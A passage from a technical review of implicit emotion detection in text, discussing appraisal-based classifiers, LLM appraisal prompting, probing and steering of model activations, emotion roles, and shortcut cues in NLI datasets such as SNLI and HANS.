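2. Another program replaced "I" and "me" with a family member. The sentence doesn't reveal whether the writer is a son or a daughter, and in such cases the program chose the youngest female, so it wrote "daughter".
3. Words like "because" determined the order of the actions, so the mother's order came before the party.
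4. The researchers gave each action an emotion, or marked it as neutral, and ended the chain with the daughter's overall emotion, which was anger.

They built 175 chains this way and tested the system on 895 other reports about family life. Three versions of the system named the right emotion for 25.1% to 29.5% of the reports. The paper compares this with a baseline of 14%, about what random guessing among seven emotions would score. But 267 of the 895 reports were about sadness, so always answering "sadness" would have scored 29.8%.

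The best version didn't use the stored chains. It looked up each action's emotion in ConceptNet, a database of common-sense facts, and chose the most frequent emotion. This is close to using an emotion lexicon that lists actions. Missing knowledge was also a problem, as even this version could classify only 625 of the reports.

In *A Rule-Based Approach to Implicit Emotion Detection in Text* (2015), Udochukwu and He tried a system that needed neither stored situations nor labelled texts. They took their rules from the OCC model, an appraisal theory named after Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins. Under one rule, the emotion is hope if the event concerns the writer, the sentence is about the future, and both the event and the sentence as a whole are positive. If the other conditions hold, the present tense gives joy and the past tense gives satisfaction. Other rules combine emotions.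 For example, distress at an event plus reproach for someone else's action gives anger.

They removed every sentence with a word from WordNet-Affect, an emotion lexicon, and tested the rules on the rest of three collections. These are the average F-scores over the emotions that the collections shared:

| Collection | NRC lexicon | Trained word-based classifier | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISEAR event reports | 21.5 | 52.5 | 51.3 |
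| News headlines | 36.4 | 58.2 | 57.3 |
| Fairy tales | 42.2 | 56.0 | 65.5 |

The rules matched a trained classifier without any labelled texts, which is a good result, but they still depended on lexical cues. The system decided whether a sentence was positive or negative by taking a majority vote of three sentiment lexicons, which list positive and negative words. "I passed my exam" contains no emotion word, but "pass" counts as positive. The system therefore relied on a wider vocabulary than emotion words alone, and used grammar to help choose between emotions.

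The rules did badly on fear, with F-scores between 14 and 32. One reason may be that they label a negative past event that concerns the writer as "fears confirmed", which the researchers scored as fear, so someone writing about a bereavement could be classified as afraid. Klinger notes more generally that such rules make the interpretation of an event explicit but don't allow reasoning under uncertainty.

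### Learning appraisals from 1,001 event reports

Hofmann and colleagues replaced hand-written rules with trained networks. They used enISEAR, a collection of 1,001 short reports that people wrote by completing the sentence "I feel [emotion] when ...". It contains 143 reports for each of seven emotions. Three annotators read each report without its emotion label and answered the seven questions about the writer. The researchers took the majority answer to each question.

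They then compared several ways to predict the emotion. Each report has one label, so micro-F1 here is the percentage of reports a system labels correctly.

| Method | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Text → emotion | 60 |
| Annotators' appraisals → emotion | 66 |
| Text → predicted appraisals → emotion | 48 |
| Text → emotion and appraisals, trained jointly | 59 |
| Oracle that picks the better of the text model and the two-step model | 70 |

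The text model was a convolutional network with GloVe vectors. Another network, given only seven yes-or-no answers and no text, beat it by six points. The largest gains were for joy, whose F1 rose from 77 to 96, and guilt, which rose from 44 to 63. Joy was easy to identify because the annotators judged 141 of the 143 joyful events pleasant, but only eight of the other 858. F1 for disgust fell from 64 to 51.

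This is the best evidence that appraisals contain much of what a classifier needs. It is weaker evidence that computing them would help, because the answers came from people who had read and understood the reports. The comparison is therefore partly between a human reader who supplied seven answers and a fairly simple network that read the text.

#### Why the two-step system did worse

When a network had to predict the appraisals, the score dropped from 66 to 48. From the network's precision of 77% and recall of 74%, we can work out that about 81% of its answers agreed with the annotators'. Each report has seven answers, so if the errors were independent, the network would get all seven right for less than a quarter of the reports.

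The two-step system also discards the text once it has the answers, so it must give the same emotion to any two reports with the same answers. It answered "yes" to attention and certainty, and "no" to everything else, for all of these events:

- a neighbour throwing rubbish into the writer's garden (anger)
- someone mistreating a bird (disgust)
- a group of homeless people in cold weather (sadness)
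- a medical operation on television (disgust)
- bees returning to a garden after several years (joy)

It therefore chose anger for all five. For the bees, the predicted appraisals were wrong, since the writer was pleased to see the bees. For the bird and the homeless people, the predicted appraisals matched the annotators', but seven answers were too few to identify the emotion.

Better predictions may also be hard to obtain, because people disagree about some appraisals. The annotators' average agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance) was 0.89 for pleasantness but 0.31 for certainty, the appraisal that distinguished the kitten example from the dog example. Even when readers agree, they can be wrong about the writer. One writer felt disgust when their mother offered them curry, but the annotators judged the event pleasant.

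Joint training does not lose the text, because the network predicts the emotion directly from it while also learning the appraisals. Joint training scored 59, so learning the appraisals did not help but did little harm.

The oracle counts a report as correct if either model got it right, which no real system can do because it requires knowing the right answer. It scored 70, but pairing the text model with random guesses would already give it about 66, because one in seven guesses would be right on the 40% of reports that the text model missed. The two-step system was right on about one in four of those reports, so it added only a little more than chance would.

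#### Errors from single words

Hofmann and colleagues also looked at reports that the text model got wrong but the annotators' appraisals got right. They noticed that a single word often seemed to have misled the model. It chose joy for a parent who felt guilty about refusing their kids something and for someone ashamed of failing a year at high school. "Kids" and "high school" are pleasant enough on their own, but appraising either event as unpleasant would rule out joy.

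The explanation is plausible, but the examples alone don't prove that these words caused the errors. Some errors clearly had another cause. For example, the text model chose sadness for a report about children on Christmas morning, even though the report contained the word "joy".

### Appraisals from the people who felt the emotion

A reader can only guess how a writer evaluated an event, so Troiano and colleagues asked the writers. For the crowd-enVENT dataset, people described 6,600 events that had made them feel one of 12 emotions, or no particular emotion. They rated each event from 1 to 5 on 21 appraisals, such as how sudden it was, how responsible they were for it, and whether it went against laws or social norms. For 1,200 of the texts, five readers each guessed the writer's emotion and ratings.

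RoBERTa reconstructed the writers' appraisals better than the readers did. When the researchers reduced each rating to yes (4 or 5) or no, its average F1 was 0.75, compared with 0.62 for the readers' majority answers. RoBERTa had learned which answers were usual from thousands of other writers' ratings, so its higher score doesn't mean that it understood the events better. Troiano and colleagues note that its lead was largest on appraisals where most writers gave similar answers, such as whether the event broke social norms (0.92 against 0.56). On pleasantness, where answers vary more with the event, it led by only 0.88 to 0.83, and on the full scale the readers' ratings were closer to the writers' than RoBERTa's were.

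The next step was to add appraisals to an emotion classifier that could still see the text. These are the F1 scores, with the macro-F1 over all 13 labels in the last column:

| Basis for the prediction | Anger | Guilt | Sadness | Surprise | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Writers' appraisals only | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Text only | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
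| Text and writers' appraisals | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Text and predicted appraisals | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Predicted appraisals raised the overall score by only one point, and even the writers' own ratings raised it by only two. The gains were larger for a few emotions, especially guilt. With predicted appraisals, the model recognised about seven more of the 50 guilt texts in the test set, mostly because it confused guilt with shame less often. But it did worse on surprise.

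The appraisals alone did much worse than the text, the reverse of what Hofmann and colleagues had found. Crowd-enVENT has 13 labels, compared with seven in the earlier study, and RoBERTa is a much stronger text model than the earlier convolutional network with GloVe. The ratings also came from the writers, whereas the earlier answers came from readers and so reflected their understanding of the text. Appraisals also don't fully determine people's emotions. Troiano and colleagues point out that Smith and Ellsworth could identify the right one of 15 emotions from a person's appraisals only 42% of the time.

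Predicted appraisals probably add little, because a network computes them from the text, so they can't contain information about the emotion that the text lacks. They could still help by putting that information in a form that is easier to use, or because the network learned from 21 extra ratings for every training text. Both advantages shrink as the text model improves.

Predicted appraisals did correct some mistakes. One writer had eaten a flatmate's food without permission, and the text model chose sadness. The appraisal model gave the writer the highest rating for responsibility, and the combined model chose guilt. Another text reads "His toenails where massive". The text model chose pride, and Klinger suggests that it had associated "massive" with pride. The combined model chose disgust. Troiano and colleagues picked these examples from texts where appraisals helped, so the examples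 show how appraisals can help but not how often they do.

People apparently don't need to get a writer's appraisals right to recognise the emotion. All five readers recognised the disgust in the text about toenails, although their appraisal ratings were among the furthest from the writer's.

### Asking language models to explain the appraisal

A large language model can write out an appraisal in ordinary sentences, which preserves more detail than seven answers or 21 ratings. In *CAREBench*, Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps. They collected 1,000 accounts of real events, averaging 95 tokens each. Each writer selected every emotion they had felt and explained their appraisal of the event: how relevant it was, how certain they were, whether it fitted their goals, how much control they had, and who was accountable. Five readers did the same for 500 of the accounts.

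The researchers tested six models. Given only the account, the strongest models identified the writer's negative emotions better than the human readers did, with an F1 of 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.63 for GPT-5.2, compared with 0.56 for the readers. They were worse than the readers on positive emotions, at 0.49 and 0.56 compared with 0.62.

The researchers then added an explanation of the appraisal to the prompt, written either by the person who had lived through the event or by the model itself. The table gives the F1 for negative emotions, which they calculated for each account and then averaged:

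| Model | Account alone | Change with the writer's explanation | Change with the model's own explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.639 | −0.009 | −0.055 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.630 | −0.003 | −0.103 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.617 | −0.010 | −0.048 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.601 | +0.005 | −0.073 |
| PsyLLM | 0.593 | −0.029 | −0.039 |
| EmoLlama | 0.532 | +0.009 | −0.017 |

PsyLLM is fine-tuned on counselling dialogues and EmoLlama on emotion data. Every model did worse with its own explanation. GPT-5.2 was one of the two strongest models, and its performance fell the most.

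The writers' explanations made little difference on this measure. But they raised F1 in most models when the researchers pooled all the labels or averaged over emotions, because the models found more of the emotions the writers had felt. With the explanations, all six models also predicted the writers' appraisal ratings better. So the models could use a good explanation, but their own weren't good enough to help.

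Sun and colleagues noticed that the models' explanations often used exaggerated emotional language, and suggest this is one way the explanations caused errors. If the model describes a mildly annoyed writer as "devastated", it adds a misleading emotion word to the prompt. Removing such words from the explanations would show how much they contribute to the errors.

The result seems to conflict with the gains from three-step prompting on implicit reviews, but the tasks are different. The models only had to label the reviews positive, negative or neutral, and a single inference about the product was often enough. Choosing between anger, guilt and sadness requires finer judgements about accountability, control and certainty, the appraisals that models had the most trouble with in CAREBench. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) reports a similar pattern. All the models tested linked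 emotions to whether an event helped a person's goals, but even OpenAI's o3 did not reliably link particular emotions to who was accountable.

CAREBench also tested whether models respond to a change in the appraisal. The researchers found cases where the writer and a reader had rated an appraisal on opposite sides of the midpoint, and replaced the writer's explanation with the reader's. For negative emotions, the predictions of Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen mostly moved in the same direction as the human ratings. Llama and PsyLLM responded less, although their F1 scores for negative emotions had been only slightly lower. A model can therefore choose reasonable labels without relying much on the appraisal.

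Appraisal prompts are fairly new. *Explainable Emotion and Mental Health Reasoning in Large Language Models* (November 2026) still described appraisal-based reasoning as unexplored on existing emotion and mental health datasets, and proposed prompts for it.

### Appraisals inside language models

A model might evaluate events internally even if it explains its evaluations badly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) looked for appraisals in language models' activations as the models processed texts from crowd-enVENT.

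Researchers first trained probes to predict a text's emotion from the activations of ten models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. In all ten, accuracy didn't improve much after the middle layers. In the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, it leveled off at layer 10 of 16. Copying the output of the attention units in layers 9 to 11 from one text to another often transferred the emotion. Layer 9 was also the first to focus on the words that mattered most for the emotion.

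They then trained a separate probe for each appraisal, which predicts the writer's rating from the activations x:

r_a = v_a · x + b_a.

The vector v_a is the direction in which the activations change as the rating for appraisal a rises. In Llama 3.2 1B, the emotion and appraisal vectors were related roughly as appraisal theory predicts.

To test whether these directions affect the model's answers, they took each vector v_a and removed the part that the other appraisals' vectors could account for. This left a vector z_a specific to that appraisal. They added it to the activations at layer 9:

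x → x + β z_a / ‖z_a‖,

where β sets the strength of the change, and a negative β lowers the appraisal. The text stayed the same. Raising the appraisal that another person was responsible made the model answer "anger" more often, and lowering it made it answer "guilt" more often. Raising pleasantness increased joy and pride, while lowering it increased sadness, guilt and anger.

This suggests that the model's activations contain something like appraisals and that changing them can change the answer. It doesn't show that the model normally computes an appraisal first and derives the emotion from it. Adding the direction for pleasantness would produce more "joy" answers even in a model that never uses appraisals, if that direction partly overlaps with the one for joy. Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals may only be correlated with emotions inside the model, or that emotions may influence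 appraisals instead.

The steering results come from one small model. They held at layer 9, but changes to earlier layers gave implausible emotions and changes to later ones had no effect. The paper also gives conflicting results for raising pleasantness and another person's responsibility together. The main text reports more pride and no joy, while a figure caption reports more joy, as the theory would predict.

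The choice of texts limits what the study can show about implicit emotion. The researchers analysed only texts that the model had classified correctly, so the results don't explain its failures. They also didn't exclude texts with emotion words, and crowd-enVENT contains many, so a direction for pleasantness could partly reflect words such as "wonderful".

### Can predicted appraisals rest on lexical cues?

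Adding appraisals doesn't remove a shortcut if the appraisals depend on the same words. A network could learn to treat "wonderful" as a sign that an event was pleasant and "sorry" as a sign that the writer was responsible, then derive joy or guilt from those appraisals. It would still fail on the same texts, despite the extra step.

Appraisal scores can't rule this out, because anyone who knows the emotion can guess most of the appraisals. In enISEAR, annotators held the writer responsible in 93% of the guilt reports but only 6% of the anger reports. By Hofmann and colleagues' counts, a system that knew only a report's emotion and gave the most common answers for that emotion would match 83% of the annotators' answers. Always giving the most common answer to each question, regardless of emotion, would match 72%. Their trained classifier matched about 81%, so we can't tell from its score whether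 it evaluated the events or recognised the emotions from lexical cues and filled in the usual appraisals.

The classifier can't have relied entirely on correctly recognising the emotion, since the text model named the right emotion for only 60% of the reports. But it could have used individual words as cues for each appraisal. The family "thought" the kitten was lost, and "thought" suggests uncertainty whatever the event. The dog "died", which suggests certainty. "His" at the start of the text about toenails might be enough to suggest that the writer wasn't responsible.

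People also seem to use the emotion as a guide to the appraisals. Hofmann and colleagues once showed annotators the emotion labels during training, and agreement rose to 0.83, compared with 0.62 to 0.67 without the labels.

Pairs of texts with nearly the same words would also test appraisals better. A system that evaluates the event should rate the tyrant's death as more pleasant than the dog's, and change its responsibility rating when "I broke her necklace" becomes "She broke my necklace".

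## Does knowing who feels what, and why, help?

"The thief hit my sister" and "My sister hit the thief" contain the same five words, and neither names a feeling. After the first event, the sister is probably frightened and the writer angry. After the second, the writer may be proud of her. To choose correctly, a classifier has to know who hit whom and whose emotion to name. Supplying this information as roles helps when a model must name a particular person's emotion, but most of the tests used texts with emotion words.

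### Semantic roles and emotion roles

A semantic role is the part that someone or something plays in an event. In the first sentence, the thief is the agent, who acts, and the sister is the patient, whom the action affects. The second sentence swaps their roles. A bag of words, which records only how often each word occurs, can't distinguish the two sentences, and neither can averaged word vectors.

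Transformers receive word order, but who did what to whom may have little influence on how they represent a sentence. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared four large language models' internal representations of sentences with people's judgements of how similar the sentences were. Sentences with similar grammar had similar representations in the models whether or not the same person was the agent, whereas people's judgements depended on who did what. Some of the models' attention units reliably tracked these roles, so the information was present, but it affected the models' representations less than it affected people's judgements.

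Emotions have roles of their own. FrameNet, a database that sorts English words by the kind of situation they describe, lists the roles involved in each kind, and emotion researchers mostly use four from its entry for emotion. Oberländer, Reich and Klinger (2020), in *Experiencers, Stimuli, or Targets*, illustrate them with "John hates cars because they pollute the environment":

| Role | Meaning | Words in the sentence |
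|---|---|---|
| Experiencer | Who feels the emotion | "John" |
| Cue | The words that express it | "hates" |
| Target | At whom or what it is directed | "cars" |
| Stimulus | What caused it | "pollute the environment" |

Target and stimulus are easy to confuse. In Klinger's example, you are angry at a friend who ate your emergency supply of chocolate. The friend is the target, and eating the chocolate is the stimulus. You can't be sad *at* someone, so sadness has a stimulus but no target.

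Bostan, Kim and Klinger (2019), in *GoodNewsEveryone*, had people mark who feels what, and why, in 5,000 news headlines. One headline reports that a couple "infuriated officials" by landing a helicopter in a nature reserve. If it began "A cheerful couple", a lexicon would detect both anger and joy but not who felt which, while the annotations would link the anger to the officials and the joy to the couple.

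People often disagree about the roles, though. Two of five annotators chose the couple as the target in the helicopter headline, one chose the officials, one chose the helicopter and one chose nothing. Across the whole collection, agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.40 for the experiencer, 0.31 for the cue, 0.28 for the stimulus and 0.15 for the target. It was only 0.09 for the main emotion, so even a good classifier would score badly on these labels.

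### Removing and marking roles

Oberländer and colleagues tested which roles a classifier needs. They used GoodNewsEveryone and four other collections:

- ECA, 2,558 passages from literature
- REMAN, 1,720 passages from literature
- ElectoralTweets, 4,056 tweets about the 2012 US election
- Emotion-Stimulus, 2,414 sentences based on FrameNet's emotion entries

They trained two networks, RoBERTa and a bi-LSTM, which reads GloVe vectors in both directions. In one setting, they replaced the words of a role with a mask, so the example became "John hates cars because they" followed by three masks. In another, they masked everything except the role. In a third, they kept the whole text and put markers around the role. These are the macro-F1 scores for the stimulus, out of 100:

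| Collection and network | Whole text | Stimulus removed | Stimulus alone | Stimulus marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECA, bi-LSTM | 39 | 48 | 23 | 51 |
| ECA, RoBERTa | 68 | 7 | 7 | 73 |
| REMAN, bi-LSTM | 25 | 19 | 4 | 12 |
| REMAN, RoBERTa | 66 | 47 | 4 | 43 |
| ElectoralTweets, bi-LSTM | 25 | 21 | 11 | 27 |
| ElectoralTweets, RoBERTa | 34 | 34 | 11 | 32 |
| GoodNewsEveryone, bi-LSTM | 12 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
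| GoodNewsEveryone, RoBERTa | 31 | 7 | 23 | 34 |
| Emotion-Stimulus, bi-LSTM | 90 | 90 | 18 | 92 |
| Emotion-Stimulus, RoBERTa | 98 | 99 | 5 | 98 |

Marking the stimulus raised scores on ECA by 12 points for the bi-LSTM and 5 for RoBERTa. Elsewhere, the gains were at most 3 points, and REMAN scores fell by 13 and 23 points. Markers don't remove information, so a loss of 23 points suggests that training was unstable on this small collection, where only 609 passages had a stimulus to mark.

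The gain on ECA may have little to do with understanding events. The bi-LSTM also improved, from 39 to 48, when the stimulus was removed. In one passage, somebody's "angry outbreak" has "saddened" the narrator. The stimulus contains the misleading word "angry", and removing the stimulus leaves only "saddened", which gives the right answer. Markers could help in the same way, by indicating which emotion word to ignore. The result for the cue in REMAN is similar. Marking the cue raised RoBERTa's score from 66 to 78, its largest gain in any test, and the marked words were the ones that expressed the emotion.

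#### Scores that suggest a constant answer

Several of RoBERTa's lowest scores are what a network would get by giving every text the same label. This complicates Oberländer and colleagues' conclusion that the stimulus is critical, which they base on the drop in scores without it. ECA's detailed results cover six emotions. A network that always chose an emotion that is correct for a quarter of the passages would have a recall of 100% for that emotion and zero for the other five, which averages 17%. Its precision for the chosen emotion would be 25%, so its F1 would be 40% for that emotion and about 7% averaged over all six. Without the stimulus, RoBERTa had an average recall of 17% and an average F1 (macro-F1) of 7%.

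With the stimulus alone, RoBERTa also did no better than random guessing on two other datasets. Its recall was 14% on Emotion-Stimulus, which has seven labels, and 11% on REMAN, which has nine. These scores probably reflect failed training, so they are weak evidence about what the stimulus contributes. On ECA, the bi-LSTM scored 48 on the same masked passages, so the passages still contained plenty of evidence.

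Missing annotations may also have lowered some scores. Only 820 of the 2,414 texts in Emotion-Stimulus have a marked stimulus. If the researchers kept the unmarked texts when testing the stimulus alone, about two-thirds of the inputs contained only masks.

The headlines give better evidence that the stimulus carries emotional information. RoBERTa scored 23 when given only the stimulus and 31 when given the whole headline. However, the stimulus makes up more than half of the headline on average, and sometimes nearly all of it, and it can include emotion words.

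#### The experiencer as a shortcut

Removing the experiencer from headlines raised the bi-LSTM's score from 12 to 15. Oberländer and colleagues suggest that the experiencer can mislead a classifier, which might learn to link a particular person with a particular emotion. The most common word in this role was "Trump", appearing 401 times. They are cautious about this result because RoBERTa didn't improve without the experiencer. The bi-LSTM also had a recall of only 14% on whole headlines, so it had learned very little that removing a name could improve.

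Telling a model who feels an emotion can give it a new lexical cue, such as "woman" or a name, as well as useful information about the event. This concern applies to large language models too. *Angry Men, Sad Women* (2024) reports that these models reproduce gender stereotypes when they attribute emotions to people. *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (2025) tests how four models rate the intensity of an emotion when the social groups of the person who experiences the event and the person who judges it are varied.

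### Different emotions in the same event

Most emotion datasets label each text from one perspective, usually the writer's or the reader's. *x-enVENT* (Troiano, Oberländer and colleagues, 2022) instead labels the emotions of every experiencer, meaning everyone affected by the event. In "I shouted at a colleague", the writer probably feels guilty and the colleague sad. It has 720 texts, mostly from enISEAR, and 1,329 experiencers. Four trained students labelled each text.

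A person counted as an experiencer only if they were aware of the event. In "Helen didn't notice that Julia lost her keys", only Julia qualifies. If Julia loses Helen's keys and Helen isn't bothered, both qualify, but Helen's label is "no emotion". The students agreed well on who the experiencers were (exact-match F1 of 0.86) and moderately on what the experiencers felt (kappa of 0.62).

When the writer felt joy, 70% of the emotion labels for other people in the same texts were also joy. Negative emotions were shared less often. When the writer felt guilty, for example, 32% of the other people's labels were sadness, 20% were anger and only 11% were guilt. A classifier that gives one answer per text will therefore often be wrong about somebody, even if it identifies the event correctly.

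In *Experiencer-Specific Emotion and Appraisal Prediction*, Wegge, Troiano and colleagues (2022) used these texts to test whether a classifier can tell the people in them apart. They fine-tuned a small version of RoBERTa on 612 texts and tested it on 108. The model was given a text with markers around one person and predicted that person's emotions. Because the writer often appears only as "I", they added a special word to stand for the writer and put the markers around it. A baseline without markers learned to predict all the emotions in a text, and its prediction was applied to every person in that text.

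| Emotion | F1 without markers | F1 with markers |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 54 | 68 |
| Disgust | 65 | 69 |
| Fear | 58 | 61 |
| Joy | 62 | 68 |
| Sadness | 62 | 74 |
| Shame or guilt | 49 | 61 |
| Other emotions | 10 | 12 |
| No emotion | 42 | 62 |
| Macro-F1 | 51 | 60 |

The gains were largest for emotions that tend to differ between people in the same event, and smaller for joy, fear and disgust, which people more often share. In one example, the writer had lost a necklace borrowed from a sister. With markers, the model assigned sadness and shame to the writer, and both sadness and "no emotion" to the sister, all matching the annotations. The model also became much better at predicting who was responsible for each event, which is one of the appraisals. The correlation with the annotators' ratings of a person's own responsibility rose from 0.31 to 0.68.

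This is the clearest benefit from roles in any of these studies, but part of it follows from the design. The baseline had to give everyone in a text the same answer, so it could not be fully right about both a guilty writer and a sad colleague. The marked model could also have gained by learning general differences between writers and other people. In x-enVENT, about 37% of the other people were labelled "no emotion", compared with 6% of the writers. Learning that difference alone would help on "no emotion", where the improvement was largest. A better baseline would be told whether the question was about the writer or somebody else, but not which person in the text.

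### Do models use the words that describe the cause?

Markers might be unnecessary if models already relied on the cause of an emotion. Singh, Caragea and Li (2023) tested whether they do in *Language Models (Mostly) Do Not Consider Emotion Triggers When Predicting Emotion*, using 900 posts from GoEmotions, CancerEmo and a set of tweets about hurricanes. Three linguistics students marked the triggers, the words that describe what caused the emotion, and agreed closely (kappa of 0.91). In "We were really blessed with very good doctors", labelled joy, the trigger is "very good doctors".

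The researchers then compared the triggers with the words that mattered most to each model. For EmoBERTa, a fine-tuned model based on RoBERTa, they used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word raises or lowers the score for a prediction. They prompted GPT-4, Llama 2 and Alpaca to name the emotion and list the words most important for detecting it. They also compared the triggers with EmoLex words and with keyphrases, which a program had chosen to represent each text's main topics. The table gives the range of overlap with the triggers over the three collections:

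| Words compared with the triggers | Overlap (F1) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's list | 0.65–0.68 |
| Llama 2's list | 0.25–0.28 |
| Alpaca's list | 0.23–0.25 |
| EmoBERTa's important words | 0.18–0.21 |
| Topic keyphrases | 0.18–0.20 |
| EmoLex words | 0.05–0.08 |

EmoLex words hardly overlapped with the triggers, so a classifier that depends on emotion words makes little use of the words that describe the cause. EmoBERTa's important words didn't match the triggers well either, and they correlated more strongly with the topic keyphrases (0.82 to 0.96) than with EmoLex words (0.38 to 0.71). Singh and colleagues conclude that models depend less on emotion words, and more on topic, than they had expected. This fits the evidence of topic bias, although a correlation as high as 0.71 with emotion words is substantial.

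GPT-4's result is harder to interpret, because the words a model lists may not be the ones that determined its answer. One way to test this would be to remove the listed words and see whether the answer changes. The prompt may also have influenced the list. According to the paper's main text, the worked examples in the prompt presented annotated triggers as the important words, although the examples in the appendix include emotional wording such as "really blessed". Without examples, the overlap was much lower.

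The study also doesn't show that using triggers makes a model more accurate. GPT-4 had the highest accuracy and the most overlap, but it was also the most capable model. Comparing one model's accuracy on posts where it did and didn't use the trigger would be more informative.

### Extracting emotions and causes together

Another approach, emotion-cause pair extraction, trains a model to find a clause that expresses an emotion and the clause that explains it. Klinger reports that each task helps with the other, but that by 2023 nobody had built a model that predicted the full set of roles and the links between them.

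Models that extract the causes of emotions can also learn shortcuts. A cause often appears close to the emotion it explains, so a model can guess the cause from its position. *Span-level Emotion-Cause-Category Triplet Extraction with Instruction Tuning LLMs and Data Augmentation* (2025) describes earlier work that found many cause extractors relied on the relative position of clauses and did worse when position was unclear. Its own method instead fine-tunes large language models to extract the emotion, its category and its cause together.

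Other recent work covers texts in which one emotion has several causes. *Why We Feel What We Feel* (2025) evaluates 26 language models on finding emotions and their triggers in product reviews. *SEER* (2025) tests whether large language models can find the exact words that are evidence of an emotion, sometimes among neutral sentences. Recent papers on pair extraction include *Generation or Judgement?* (2026), on conversations, and *Agent-Guided Evidence Acquisition for Emotion-Cause Pair Extraction* (Pan, Xia and Chan, 2026). Finding the cause of an emotion that a clause already expresses is a different problem from inferring an unstated emotion from its cause.

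### What about texts without emotion words?

Very little of this evidence comes from implicit text. All 1,720 REMAN passages have a marked cue, as do 4,736 of the 5,000 headlines and 2,930 of the 4,056 election tweets. Bostan and colleagues selected some of the headlines because they contained many EmoLex words. Emotion-Stimulus consists of sentences chosen through FrameNet's emotion entries. ECA has no marked cues, but its published examples contain words like "fearing" and "surprise".

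A cue isn't always an emotion word. The most common cue words include "killed" and "crisis" in the headlines and "Obama" in the tweets, so these counts don't show exactly how many texts are implicit. Removing the cues brings the texts closer to implicit, and RoBERTa's score fell by only four points on both the headlines and the tweets when they were removed. But Oberländer and colleagues didn't test whether marking the stimulus helped once the cue was gone.

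The experiencer study comes closest to testing this on texts without emotion words. Most of its texts have a gap where the writer named the emotion, as in "I felt ... when my grandad passed away". But some still contain other emotional language, such as "hateful" in a text about an ex-husband and "terrible" in one about dog mess. Wegge and colleagues don't report separate scores for texts without such words.

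A direct test could use pairs like the thief and the sister, with the event placed among a few neutral sentences so that its location isn't obvious. Several readers would name each person's emotion from the text alone. The researchers would keep only the pairs where readers agreed and where reversing the roles changed the answer. A bag-of-words model could then get at most half of the answers right. Each text would also have an explicit version that includes a sentence naming the emotion.

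Every model would be told whose emotion to predict, so that markers couldn't help merely by making the question clearer. One version of the model would train and be tested with markers around the event and the people in it, showing who was the agent and who was the patient. A control version would have the same markers in random places. If F is the score, the extra benefit of roles for implicit text is

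(F_correct − F_random) on implicit texts − (F_correct − F_random) on explicit texts.

A positive result would show that roles help most in text without emotion words. Researchers could adapt some existing material to test this. In one of Lv and colleagues' items, Lucy's brother Mike accidentally shows his classmates an old video of her princess performance. The item asks only about Lucy's emotion, but Mike probably feels something different.

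Ordinary text has no human markers, so the last step would be to replace them with predicted ones. This could remove much of the benefit, since Bostan and colleagues' baseline for finding roles in headlines had an F1 of only 0.48 for experiencers and 0.37 for causes.

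## How does the emotion case compare with shortcuts in other language tasks?

Much of what researchers know about shortcuts in language comes from natural language inference, the task in MultiNLI. A system decides whether a premise sentence implies a hypothesis sentence (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). The best-known shortcuts in this task come from how people wrote the examples. An emotion word, however, is real evidence of an emotion, so a remedy for the emotion case should do something different.

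### Answering without the premise

For two large inference datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier, based on words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. The task should be close to impossible without the premise, but the classifier was right on 67.0% of SNLI, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the same baseline.

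The workers' habits explain this. To write a contradiction, they often used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "animal" for a dog. For neutral hypotheses, they added details that the premise left open, using words like "tall" and "sad". So "sad" is a sign of the neutral label in SNLI only because of how the workers wrote the sentences, while in an emotion dataset it is good evidence of sadness. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that the link between negation and contradiction disappears in text people produce under more natural conditions.

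Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into easy examples, which their classifier got right without the premise, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full inference models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. Some hard examples are probably hard for other reasons, such as a wrong label, so the gap overstates the models' reliance on these cues.

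The problem is also widespread in natural language inference. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) describes earlier work in which models that were not shown the premise did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that a small pretrained transformer scored 61.6% on SNLI without the premise and 89.4% with it. The paper argues that 61.6%, rather than 33.3%, is the right baseline for judging models on SNLI. For emotion, the equivalent baseline would be the score of a classifier that uses only individual words.

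### Word overlap and the HANS test

Models can also use the premise crudely, answering "entailment" whenever it contains all the words of the hypothesis. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,158 MultiNLI training examples that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could keep the rule and handle those examples with a second crude rule about negation.

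HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates, checks for three such rules. Each rule gives the right answer for only half of its pairs.

| Rule: the premise implies ... | Premise | Hypothesis that the rule wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" | "The doctor paid the actor" |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" | "The actor danced" |
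| any complete clause or phrase in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" | "The artist slept" |

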